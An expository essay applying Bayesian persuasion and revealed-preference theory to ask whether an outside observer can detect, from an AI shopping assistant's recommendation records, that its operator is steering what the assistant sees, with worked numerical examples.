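# Can an AI assistant's recommendations show that an operator is steering what it sees? Revealed-preference tests for Bayesian persuasion

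## The assistant, the operator and the outside observer

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through information. A sender decides what a receiver gets to learn, and the receiver then makes its own decision. The sender can change what the receiver does without paying or lying to anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) set out the general model in *Bayesian Persuasion* and applied it to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople.

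AI assistants are a new kind of receiver. A company that deploys one (the operator) chooses which documents the model retrieves, the order in which options appear, and what goes into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. If the company also earns money from some of the options, it has a reason to let that income influence these choices. An outsider such as a regulator or a researcher usually cannot inspect the choices, but may be able to collect a record of what the assistant recommended and whether it suited the user. Can such a record show that the operator was steering the assistant through what it saw? *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) provides a formal test for the general problem of a decision maker and a hidden sender. Outside the laboratory, Mensch envisions applying it to news websites and their readers.

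Companies with products to promote already run, or pay for, AI agents that help people choose. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*, describes a shopping agent that filled a $64.21 cart from a handwritten list and chose the brand wherever the list named none. The article doesn't explain how brands get into the agent's picks. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announces a test in which a person who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. Neither source reports hidden steering.

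### One sponsored product and one rival

Suppose a shopping assistant must recommend either S, a product whose seller pays the operator, or a rival product, R. The set of options open to the assistant in a task is its *menu*, here {S, R}. The *state* is whether S fits the user's needs, which the assistant does not see directly. S fits 30 in 100 users of this kind, so the assistant's *prior*, the probability it gives to a fit before receiving further information, is 0.3.

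A *utility* is a number for each pair of recommendation and state. Recommending S is worth 0.5 if it fits and -0.5 if it does not. R is a safe choice, worth 0 either way. These numbers describe an assistant that works for the user, and the operator's commission does not enter into them. When the state is uncertain, the theory assumes that the assistant maximises *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states. If p is the probability that S fits, the expected utility of recommending S is

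0.5 × p + (-0.5) × (1 - p) = p - 0.5.

R gives a utility of 0, so S is at least as good as R exactly when p is 0.5 or more, which is the assistant's *threshold*. At exactly 0.5 the two tie, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. At the prior of 0.3, the expected utility of S is -0.2. An assistant that learns nothing more will recommend R to everyone, so the seller of S gets no recommendations for its money.

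The operator can change this by changing what the assistant learns. Suppose the retrieval step runs a compatibility check and passes the assistant a report of either "match" or "no match". The check returns "match" for 70% of the users whom S fits and 20% of those whom it does not. A rule that fixes how often each piece of information appears in each state is called a *signal scheme*. For 100 typical users, this scheme gives the following results.

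| | S fits | S does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report reads "match" | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Report reads "no match" | 9 | 56 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

After reading the report, the assistant updates its belief using *Bayes' rule*. The probability of a state given a signal equals the prior probability of the state times the chance of the signal in that state, divided by the overall chance of the signal. For "match" this is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6. This is the assistant's *posterior*, and it exceeds the threshold, so the assistant recommends S. After "no match" the posterior is 0.09 / 0.65, or about 0.14, so the assistant recommends R.

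The operator has raised recommendations of S from 0 to 35 in 100 users, and S does not fit 14 of those 35. Whether this has harmed the users depends on the comparison. Over the 100 users, the recommendations are worth 21 × 0.5 - 14 × 0.5 = 3.5, against 0 if the assistant had learned nothing and 15 if a perfect check had led it to recommend S only to the 30 users whom it fits. Steering by information can therefore leave users better off than if the assistant had learned nothing, and still deprive them of most of the benefit of full information. A scheme designed to sell S would get the operator more than 35 recommendations.

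The shopping assistant faces the same problem as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example, with the stakes halved. In that example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, and the judge initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

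Two features of the courtroom carry over as assumptions. First, the prosecutor must report the outcome of the investigation honestly, whatever it is, so he can influence the judge only by choosing which investigation to run. He need not know whether the defendant is guilty, just as the operator need not know whether S fits a particular user, as long as the operator's check depends on whether it does. Second, the judge knows which investigation he chose. In the formal model, the receiver observes the signal scheme as well as the signal, so she can apply Bayes' rule correctly. The theory therefore rules out the mistake of an assistant that takes every "match" as proof of a fit.

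### Who sees what

In the model, the operator is the sender and the assistant is the receiver. The third party is the *observer*, whom Mensch calls the analyst. The observer knows some things about the interaction but not others.

The observer knows the prior and the assistant's utility for every recommendation in every state. The observer also has *state-dependent choice data*, which record how often the assistant recommended each option for each menu and state. In the running example, the data would show that the assistant recommended S to 70% of the users it fits and 20% of the others, and recommended R to the rest. Collecting these data requires finding out afterwards whether S fitted, including for users who were recommended R.

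The observer does not know what the operator wants and does not see the operator's pipeline, which includes the retrieval step, the ranking, the system prompt and the reports that reached the model. Under one of Mensch's two interpretations, the observer can learn that a sender exists only from its influence on the decision maker. Under the other, the observer knows that the sender exists but not what it prefers. An assistant usually falls between the two, since everyone knows that some company deployed it but few outsiders know what that company does to its inputs.

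### Reasoning from choices to aims

The test belongs to the revealed-preference tradition in economics. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces this tradition to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to remove utility from the theory of demand because nobody could measure it. Economists in the tradition ended up doing nearly the reverse, and developed tools for building utility functions from records of choice. A revealed-preference test checks whether *any* aim of a given kind could have produced the recorded choices, without assuming what the person wants. For example, a shopper buys one coffee and two teas for $5 in a week when coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2, although two coffees and one tea would have cost $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea for $5, although the first week's basket would now have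 cost $4. If the shopper likes having more of both goods, buying the first basket when the second was cheaper shows a preference for the first. By the same reasoning, the second week's choice shows a preference for the second basket, so no utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain both choices.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases and prices fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no contradiction of this sort, meaning a cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict link (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A computer can check this by looking for a utility number u and a positive weight λ for each purchase such that, for any two purchases s and t, u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t), with both costs taken at the prices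 of t. For the shopper above, this requires both u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2), which is impossible because each utility would have to be smaller than the other. Had the shopper bought the $4 basket in both weeks, the inequalities would hold with both utilities at 0 and both weights at 1.

The words "of a given kind" matter because without some restriction on the aim there is nothing to test. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits every possible list of purchases, because somebody who is indifferent between all baskets can buy any of them. Afriat assumes that more is better. Mensch faces the same problem with a sender who does not care what the receiver does, so he requires that the sender supply information only when this leaves it strictly better off than supplying none.

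### What "consistent with" means

*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) states the theorem as a condition for observations to be "consistent with utility maximization". Data are consistent with a hypothesis of this type if at least one utility function of the permitted kind makes every recorded choice a best choice. The existence of such a function does not show how the choices came about.

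Suppose the coffee drinker chooses between the two baskets each week by tossing a coin. Of the four possible histories, only the one in which the more expensive basket comes up both weeks produces a contradiction, so a shopper with no aim passes three times in four. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, treat this as a central problem in interpreting such tests. They describe a common remedy, due to Stephen Bronars, which is to calculate how often random choices on the same budgets would fail. If random choices would rarely fail, a pass is weak evidence. They add that when data pass, many different preferences usually fit them equally well. A failure is more informative, at least with clean data, because it rules out every aim of the permitted kind.

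Philosophers disagree about whether a revealed preference can be a cause. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who calls it a "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that someone chooses an option because its utility is higher, when the utility merely records the choice. Vredenburgh replies that a stable disposition to choose in a certain way can explain behaviour causally, since the behaviour would have been different had the disposition been different. Beck rejects the idea that preferences are only patterns of choice, partly because "she chose it because she preferred it" would then mean "she chose it because she chose it".

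To say that an operator steered an assistant is to say that the assistant would have made different recommendations under a different policy for what it sees. This is a causal claim on any account of preference, so we can assess it without settling this dispute. Proving that a suitable utility function exists does not establish the claim.

Beck raises another difficulty. Choices reveal aims only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, an onlooker who ignores that belief will conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. The observer of an assistant does not see its beliefs either. Mensch gets around this by taking the receiver's utility as known and inferring its beliefs from its choices. The unknown aim is then the sender's. The sender chooses a distribution of beliefs from those that honest information could induce,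 as Afriat's consumer chooses a basket from a budget, and the observer tests whether any aim would make that choice the best one.

### Where the readings part

Mensch proves that state-dependent choice data are consistent with an optimal persuader if and only if they meet two conditions. The first is that the receiver's choices are sensible given the information they imply, and the second excludes certain ways of rearranging that information. The result assumes nothing about what the sender wants except that it gains from persuading. This is the best argument that choices can expose a hidden persuader, because an optimising operator's recommendations must meet both conditions and many conceivable records of recommendations would not.

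A sceptic will answer that the order is weak evidence of motive. Mensch himself gives an example in which the decision maker picks the right option in every state. The data pass the test because a sender with exactly the receiver's preferences would have arranged for those choices. In the shopping case, an operator that cared only about its users would run a perfect check, and its record would pass too. A regulator wants to know whether the operator's interests differ from the user's. To determine that, the observer needs something more, such as grounds for assuming that the operator cares only about which product the assistant recommends.

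The assistant may also have selected the information itself, without anyone outside the model doing so. In the economic theory of *rational inattention*, a chooser picks its own information, weighing the benefit against a cost of attention. An assistant that uses only part of a long set of documents might make the same recommendations as one whose operator had removed the rest. Mensch finds that some datasets can be explained by an attention cost but not by a persuader, and others by a persuader but not by an attention cost. When a dataset fits both theories, the choices cannot show which one is correct.

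These readings differ on how much passing the test rules out, whether the operator's aim can be distinguished from the user's, and whether the selection took place before or after the text reached the model. For AI assistants, the theory's premises are also disputed. An operator can write "recommend S" into the system prompt without changing the information, which is not persuasion in the theory's sense. The observer cannot look up a trained model's utility function, and the model may not update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The necessary data are hard to get even when the decision makers are people. According to Mensch, an observer needs the true state, the priors, the decision makers' preferences, and enough decisions from the same menu by decision makers who share those preferences. Mensch calls applications outside the laboratory "extremely limited" so far.

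## How an operator would choose information to sway a rational assistant

With the compatibility check from the running example, the assistant recommends S to 35 users in 100. An operator who only wants to sell S can raise that to 60 with a different check, even if the assistant knows exactly how the new check works. The figure of 60 comes from the model on which Mensch's test bases its definition of an optimal persuader.

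### The order of moves

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the game in six steps. With an operator and an assistant in the two roles, they are:

1. The operator chooses a signal scheme.
2. The assistant learns which scheme the operator chose.
3. Chance settles the state. In the example, S fits with probability 0.3.
4. Chance draws a signal, with the probabilities that the scheme fixes for that state.
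5. The assistant sees the signal.
6. The assistant makes a recommendation.

The assistant's part is mechanical. Only the operator has a strategic choice, and it makes that choice before the state is settled.

Suppose the operator's utility is 1 when the assistant recommends S and 0 when it recommends R, whether or not S fits. Economists call the motives of a sender who cares only about the action, not the state, *transparent*. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2018) gives the example of salespeople who want to sell the products with higher commissions. Real operators may also care about returns and complaints, but transparent motives are the easiest case to solve.

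### Posteriors must average to the prior

Bayes' rule limits the operator because the average of the assistant's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. The compatibility check led to a posterior of 0.6 for 35% of users and 9/65 for the other 65%, which average to the prior: 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 9/65 = 0.3. The operator therefore can't make the assistant more confident in S in some cases without making it less confident in others.

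Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*. They prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other constraint, because some signal scheme produces every Bayes-plausible distribution. They also give a recipe for finding it:

chance of signal s in state ω = (posterior probability of ω after s × overall probability of s) / prior probability of ω.

The operator can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the scheme afterwards. Let v̂(p) be the operator's expected utility when the assistant holds the posterior p and makes its best recommendation. The operator chooses posteriors p₁, p₂, … and their probabilities t₁, t₂, … to

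maximise t₁ × v̂(p₁) + t₂ × v̂(p₂) + …

subject to t₁ × p₁ + t₂ × p₂ + … = p₀,

where p₀ is the prior and the t's add up to 1. With more than two states, each p is a list of probabilities and the constraint applies to every state separately.

The operator never needs more signals than there are options. Suppose the compatibility check returned "strong match" for 9 users whom S fits and 3 whom it doesn't, "weak match" for 12 whom it fits and 11 whom it doesn't, and "no match" for the rest. The posterior that S fits is 0.75 after a strong match and about 0.52 after a weak one, so the assistant recommends S after both. If the operator merges them into a single "match", the posterior is 21/35 = 0.6 and the assistant still recommends S to the same 35 people. Signals that lead to the same recommendation can always be merged this way, because an option that is best at each of several beliefs is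 also best at any average of them.

After merging, the operator might as well label its signals "recommend S" and "recommend R". These labels are evidence rather than orders, and the assistant would follow them because, given the rule that generates them, doing so maximises its expected utility. How often each recommendation occurs in each state determines the operator's and the assistant's payoffs, so an observer who lacks the original signals loses nothing relevant to either payoff.

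### The best scheme for selling S

The assistant recommends S only if S fits at least half of the users who produce the same signal. The operator should therefore show favourable material for all 30 users whom S fits, since each of them lets it show the same material for one user whom S doesn't fit. That allows 30 of the other 70, so the best scheme is to show favourable material whenever S fits and with probability 3/7 when it doesn't. The recipe gives the same probability, (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7.

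| | S fits | S does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sees favourable material | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Assistant sees none | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

After the assistant sees favourable material, its posterior probability that S fits the user is exactly 0.5, and it recommends S. When it sees none, it can be certain that S does not fit, and it recommends R. It therefore recommends S to 60% of users, although S fits only 30% of them.

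These numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. Their prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. Her verdict is correct in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

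The shopping assistant's users gain 15 in total from the 30 good recommendations of S and lose 15 from the 30 bad ones, so they end up with 0, as if the assistant had learned nothing. They cannot end up with less, because a rational receiver can always ignore the signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, that suggests their rationality is limited.

Two features of the solution hold more widely. Whenever the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least in every state, she is certain that this action is right for her. When she takes an action the sender prefers in a problem like this, she is only just willing to take it, since otherwise the sender could have sent the same signal in more of the unfavourable cases. An operator interested only in sales of S would not have chosen the original compatibility check, which had neither feature. It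 led the assistant to recommend R to 9 users whom S fits, and when the assistant recommended S, it put the probability that S fits at 0.6, although 0.5 would have been enough.

This solution relies on the assistant recommending S at a tie. An operator could avoid that reliance by showing the favourable material for 29 unsuitable users instead of 30. The posterior would then be 30/59, slightly above one half, and the assistant would recommend S to 59 users whatever its tie-breaking rule. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In finite problems, the sender's payoff does not depend on favourable tie-breaking if every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal action at some other belief. That condition holds here because S is the only optimal recommendation above 0.5 and R is the only one below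 it.

A bigger complication is that the assistant may have private information, for instance from product reviews in its training data. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the method still works if the sender averages its payoff over whatever the receiver might privately know. But this averaging smooths out the sudden change at the threshold, and the receiver is no longer necessarily indifferent when she takes the sender's preferred action.

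### Concavification

A graph gives the same solution and shows why no scheme can do better. Its horizontal axis is the probability that S fits, from 0 to 1, and its vertical axis is the operator's expected payoff. The graph of v̂ is a single step, at 0 for probabilities below 0.5 and at 1 from 0.5 upward.

A scheme with two signals gives two points on this graph, one for each posterior. The operator's payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior, 0.3, because the weights that average the two posteriors to 0.3 also average the two payoffs. For the compatibility check, the line runs from the floor at 0.14 to the top of the step at 0.6, and its height at 0.3 is 0.35. For the best scheme, the line runs from the floor at 0 to the top edge of the step at 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

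A string stretched tightly over the graph from above would rise in a straight line from 0 to the edge of the step, with height 2p up to p = 0.5, and stay level at 1 beyond. It would trace the *concave closure* of v̂, the lowest curve that is never below v̂ and never bends upwards. Finding this curve is called *concavification*. The curve's height at the prior is the most the operator can get from any scheme, however many signals it uses.

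| What the assistant learns | Posteriors | Recommendations of S per 100 users | Value to the 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the compatibility check | 0.14 and 0.6 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Whether S fits, with certainty | 0 and 1 | 30 | 15 |
| Result of the operator's best scheme | 0 and 0.5 | 60 | 0 |

The technique is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica traces it to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the country's arsenal.

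The graph can be used to solve the problem only when there are two or three states. Kamenica also reports a result by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is, in general, extremely hard. An operator with thousands of products would probably not solve the problem exactly, but it might get close by trying ranking rules and keeping those that sell more, without anyone thinking about posteriors.

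### When information helps the operator

The sender benefits from persuasion when the concave closure lies strictly above v̂ at the prior. In the example, this is true for priors strictly between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the assistant recommends S without being told anything, so the operator has nothing to gain. Mensch requires the sender to benefit in this sense.

For problems too large to draw, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a condition in terms of preferences. Persuasion can help the sender only if there is some belief that, if he held it privately, he would rather share than have the receiver act on the prior. If there is such a belief and the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, persuasion does help. The sender can then pair occasional good news that changes her action with slightly bad news the rest of the time that does not change it.

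The sender reveals nothing if v̂ is strictly concave and everything if it is strictly convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed target of his own. The lobbyist funds a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. His choice doesn't depend on how extreme his target is.

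In the lobbying model, a slanted study is never strictly better for the lobbyist than both a fully revealing study and no study. The model therefore does not explain why interested parties would fund slanted studies, as they are commonly suspected of doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where slanted studies do benefit the sponsor, the audience may not be fully rational, the sponsor may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or the payoffs may differ from those in their example. In the shopping case, slanted information does benefit the operator, because the assistant switches abruptly from R to S at the threshold.

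### Only the corner points matter

So far we have taken the operator's aim as given. The observer does not know it and would have to consider every aim an operator might have, but a result about the receiver makes this manageable.

Each option is optimal for the assistant over a set of beliefs. In the example, R is optimal from 0 to 0.5 and S from 0.5 to 1. With three states, the beliefs fill a triangle, and the options divide it into regions with straight edges. The corners of these regions are the *outer points*. In the example, they are the endpoints 0, 0.5 and 1. Whatever the sender wants, it has an optimal scheme that leads the assistant only to beliefs at outer points.

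The recommendation does not change within a region, so the sender's expected utility there is a weighted average of its utility in each state. Replacing a posterior inside the region with a suitable mixture of the region's corners therefore does not lower the sender's expected utility, and may raise it if the receiver breaks a tie in the sender's favour at a corner.

We can see this by improving the compatibility check:

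- Of the 35 users at a posterior of 0.6, move 28 to 0.5 and 7 to 1. The average is still 0.6, and the assistant still recommends S to all of them.
- Of the 65 users at 9/65, move 47 to 0 and 18 to 0.5. The average is again unchanged, but the assistant now recommends S to those 18, which brings the total to 53.
- Pool the 7 users at 1 with 7 of those at 0, so that all 14 are at 0.5. The total is now 60.

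The first two steps would not hurt an operator, whatever its aims. The last step depends on what the operator wants. An operator that cared only about the users would use only the outer points 0 and 1.

*Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) developed the method of searching only corner points to study a benevolent adviser, such as a doctor, whose patient may be distressed by the information itself. Mensch credits the version for arbitrary sender preferences to a 2017 paper by Lipnowski and Mathevet and builds his test on it. The corner points depend only on the assistant's utility and the menu, so the observer can list every posterior that needs checking without knowing anything about the operator. But the list can grow very quickly with the number of states.

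### Whether the operator can commit

The operator's best scheme works only if the operator sticks to it. The scheme shows no favourable material for 40 users, but an operator deciding case by case would rather show it for them too. An assistant that expected this would learn nothing from favourable material and would recommend R to everyone. Similarly, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) observe in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions and has no power to commit cannot credibly tell the judge anything useful.

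Commitment in this model means both that the sender follows a rule and that the receiver knows the rule. A retrieval filter or ranking rule largely meets the first requirement, because the same code runs on every query and nobody reconsiders individual cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar examples, such as a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency that scores hospitals by a set procedure. Both may know all the facts and still commit to a rule for disclosing them.

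The second requirement is harder to meet. According to Kamenica, the grading example depends on the public knowing how the school assigns its grades. Operators have little reason to publish their ranking code and can change it overnight, so the assistant and the user may not know the current rule. How a model forms beliefs when nobody has told it the rule is a separate problem.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same whether the sender must disclose the result of an investigation or can see it privately and withhold it, provided that the receiver knows which investigation the sender ran and the sender cannot fake what he discloses. If the assistant knows that the operator ran a check but sees no result, it can infer that the result was unfavorable to the operator.

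Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove, in their web appendix, that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game. So no operator can get more than 60 recommendations in 100, as long as the assistant is rational and understands what the operator is doing. If an assistant with this prior and threshold recommended S to 75% of users, information alone could not explain it.

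### What happens when commitment fails

Since 2011 economists have weakened the commitment assumption in several ways. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model a sender who commissions a report and can influence its contents with some probability. They show that the sender's payoff can drop abruptly as this probability rises.

The running example has such a drop. Suppose the filter normally follows a rule that the assistant knows, but in a randomly chosen share of cases the operator's staff can override it, and they then always show favourable material. If that share is at most 3/7, the operator can make the automatic rule stricter to compensate and still get 60 recommendations. Above 3/7, the assistant sees favourable material for more than 30 unsuitable users through overrides alone. The posterior then falls below 0.5 even if the automatic rule is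 perfectly strict, and recommendations of S fall from 60 to 0.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, first circulated in November 2025, remove much more of the sender's commitment. Their sender runs tests in private and discloses whichever results it likes, and the receiver does not know how many tests the sender was able to run. The only restriction on the sender's honesty is that it cannot fabricate results. They prove that it can still do as well as a sender with full commitment if two conditions hold. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and some action must be optimal for the receiver at some belief while being no better for the sender, in any state, than the actions in the full-commitment solution. A sender with transparent motives always meets the second condition.

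The sender manages this by using a stricter test and then cherry-picking. Suppose the operator can run one check on half of the users and two on the other half, and always discloses the result more favourable to S when there are two. If each check wrongly favours S for about 32% of unsuitable users, an unsuitable user has a 3/7 chance, averaged over the two halves, of getting at least one favourable result. An assistant that took a single favourable result at face value would put the probability of a fit at about 0.57. The assistant here allows for possible undisclosed results and arrives at 0.5, so it recommends S to 60 users, as it would under full commitment.

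A retrieval system will sometimes find nothing, so the requirement that at least one test is always possible is hard for it to meet. Arieli and Stewart show that, with transparent motives, the sender can still achieve the full-commitment outcome only if, in every state, the chance of having no test is no greater than the probability of the sender's least-preferred action under that outcome. In the running example, the assistant never recommends R when S fits, so that probability is 0 in that state, and any chance of an empty search rules out the full-commitment outcome.

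The damage is limited, however. If the search finds nothing for 10% of users regardless of fit, the operator has favourable material for only 27 of the 30 users whom S fits and can get at most 54 recommendations of S. The assistant then recommends R to 3 users whom S would have suited, so a recommendation of R no longer implies that S does not fit.

Dai and colleagues study a sender who commits publicly to a first test but can then run further tests in secret and disclose the results selectively. Whether the hidden tests matter depends on whether the receiver's beliefs are *credible*. A belief is credible if the sender would not gain by proving to the receiver that any one of the states she still considers possible is the true one. Both posteriors in the courtroom example are credible. At 0.5 the judge already convicts, so the prosecutor gains nothing by proving guilt, and at 0 the judge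 has ruled guilt out. The prosecutor can therefore still obtain his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium, and so can the operator who sells S.

This changes if the operator could still gain from a more favorable belief, as in their example with three actions. Suppose S comes in a basic and a premium version, which earn the operator 2 and 3. The assistant recommends R if the probability of a fit is below 1/3, the basic version between 1/3 and 2/3, and the premium version above that. At a prior of 0.3, the operator's best scheme under commitment leaves the assistant's probability at exactly 1/3 for 90 users in 100, and it recommends the basic version to all of them. But the operator would then like to run one more check and disclose the result only if it proves a fit, because that would turn a basic sale into a premium one. An assistant that suspects this will treat the absence of proof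 as evidence against a fit, so its probability will fall below 1/3 and it will recommend R. Dai and colleagues prove that if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender falls short of its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If the receiver knows the number, the sender can still achieve that payoff by using its remaining tests on uninformative ones and disclosing them all.

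The two papers seem to disagree about cases like this one, because Arieli and Stewart's main theorem covers every sender with transparent motives. But they make different assumptions about what the receiver may believe after a disclosure she did not expect. Arieli and Stewart allow her to dismiss even conclusive proof in their theorem, whereas Dai and colleagues require her to accept it. Dai and colleagues' requirement seems more reasonable for an assistant that can read the evidence. The latest version of Arieli and Stewart's paper also includes a result with a similar restriction, which needs a stronger condition.

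The theory's predictions are also less definite without full commitment. In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender's equilibrium payoff always lies between what it would get by revealing everything and what it would get with full commitment. For the seller of S, this range is 30 to 60 recommendations per 100 users, so a rate well below 60 does not rule out steering. The upper limit assumes that the assistant understands the operator's strategy and discounts what it sees accordingly. If the assistant took all favourable material at face value, the operator could show it for all 100 users and have S recommended to every one of them.

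## Does the assistant act well on what it was shown?

If an assistant recommended S to all 100 users, an observer would know that it had used its information badly, even without seeing that information, because recommending R to everyone would have served the users better. The first condition in Mensch's test generalises this comparison. It concerns only the assistant, and it holds if some information, whatever its source, would have made the recommendations sensible.

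### From recommendations to beliefs

The observer starts from state-dependent choice data, which record the assistant's recommendations in each state. Psychologists have collected such data since the 1830s, when Ernst Weber randomly chose which of a person's hands would hold the heavier of two weights and asked what the person felt, as Caplin (2016) recounts in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. Caplin explains that economists need these data because choice frequencies alone don't show whether someone who sometimes picks *a* and sometimes *b* has trouble telling the two apart or likes them about equally well. Mensch's observer already knows the assistant's utility, so the observer can infer from the record what the assistant must have believed.

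The calculation also requires the prior, which an experimenter can set. For data from outside the laboratory, Caplin suggests using the observed frequency of each state, provided that successive cases are independent. In the running example, the observed frequency is 30 fits in 100 users.

The *revealed posterior* is the probability of each state given that the assistant recommended a certain option. We calculate it with Bayes' rule, using the recommendation in place of the signal.

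Under the operator's best scheme, the assistant recommends S to every user it fits and to 3/7 of the others. The overall frequency of S is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the revealed posterior after S is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The assistant never recommends R when S fits, so the revealed posterior after R is 0. The observer has recovered both of the assistant's beliefs without seeing any reports. The recovery is exact only because one signal led to each recommendation. If several signals lead to S, the revealed posterior is the average of the beliefs they produce.

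### No Improving Action Switches

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show what the record must look like if the chooser updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. It must be impossible to raise utility by "switching wholesale from one action to another". They call this condition *No Improving Action Switches*, or NIAS. Let P(a, ω) be the share of all cases in which the state is ω and the assistant recommends a, and let u be its utility. For every option a that it recommends and every other option b on the menu, NIAS requires

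sum over states of P(a, ω) × u(a, ω) ≥ sum over states of P(a, ω) × u(b, ω).

The left side is the value of the recommendations of a, and the right side is the value b would have had in the same cases. Dividing both sides by the overall frequency of a gives Mensch's version, in which each option must be optimal at its revealed posterior. In the shopping case, the revealed posterior must be at least 0.5 after S and at most 0.5 after R.

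| Record | S recommended to users it fits | S recommended to other users | Revealed posterior after S | Revealed posterior after R | NIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's best scheme | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 0.5 | 0 | Passes |
| Compatibility check | 21 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 0.6 | 0.14 | Passes |
| Overeager assistant | 24 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 0.41 | 0.15 | Fails |
| Coin toss | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Fails |

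The overeager assistant responds to evidence, since it recommends S to 80% of the users whom it fits and only 50% of the rest. But its 59 recommendations of S are worth 24 × 0.5 - 35 × 0.5 = -5.5 in total, while R would have been worth 0 in the same cases. Whatever the assistant was shown, it should have recommended R in at least some of those cases. The coin-tossing assistant also fails, because a chooser who learns nothing should always recommend R.

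At this prior and threshold, NIAS requires only that the assistant recommend S to unsuitable users at no more than 3/7 of the rate for suitable ones. If we drew both rates at random between 0 and 1, about 21% of the records would pass, so the test is fairly demanding by Bronars's standard. It would be weaker at a prior of 0.5, where half of the random records would pass.

The operator's best scheme only just passes the test, because it holds the assistant exactly at its threshold. In a sample of 600 recommendations of S under that scheme, the share of fits would fall below one half nearly half the time by chance alone. An observer should therefore count a shortfall as a failure only if it is too large to be due to chance.

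### Why the condition is exact

An assistant that uses its information well must satisfy NIAS. If an option is best after each of several signals, it is also best over all of them together, as the inequality requires.

To show that NIAS is also sufficient, suppose the assistant received one of two messages, "S" or "R", with exactly the frequencies in the record. Its belief after each message would then be the revealed posterior, and NIAS guarantees that the matching recommendation is optimal at that belief. So there is at least one signal scheme under which a rational assistant would have produced the whole record. The proof in the working-paper version, Caplin and Martin (2011), takes both of these steps and also covers choosers whose utility is unknown. In that case, the observer looks for any utility function that satisfies the inequalities, at least one of them strictly, which excludes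 a chooser who is indifferent between all outcomes.

In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) extend this reasoning to several players. They characterise every outcome that can arise in equilibrium when the players may also observe signals the analyst doesn't know about.

### Mistakes that the observer cannot see

The invented messages need not resemble what the assistant saw. The record does not show which recommendations followed which signal, so the observer can only check switches that replace every instance of one recommendation with another, such as every S with R. Good decisions after one signal can therefore offset errors after another, leaving those errors undetected.

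Suppose the retrieval step rates S as a high, medium or low match:

| Rating | S fits | S does not fit | Probability of a fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 6 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Low | 6 | 50 | 0.11 |

An assistant that recommends S after a medium rating makes a mistake, because the probability of a fit is no higher than it was at the start. If it recommends S after both high and medium ratings, S fits 24 of the 44 users who get it, and the revealed posterior is about 0.55. The record still passes NIAS, though anyone who could read the ratings would notice the error at once. Users gain 2 in total, but would have gained 6 if the assistant had recommended S only after a high rating.

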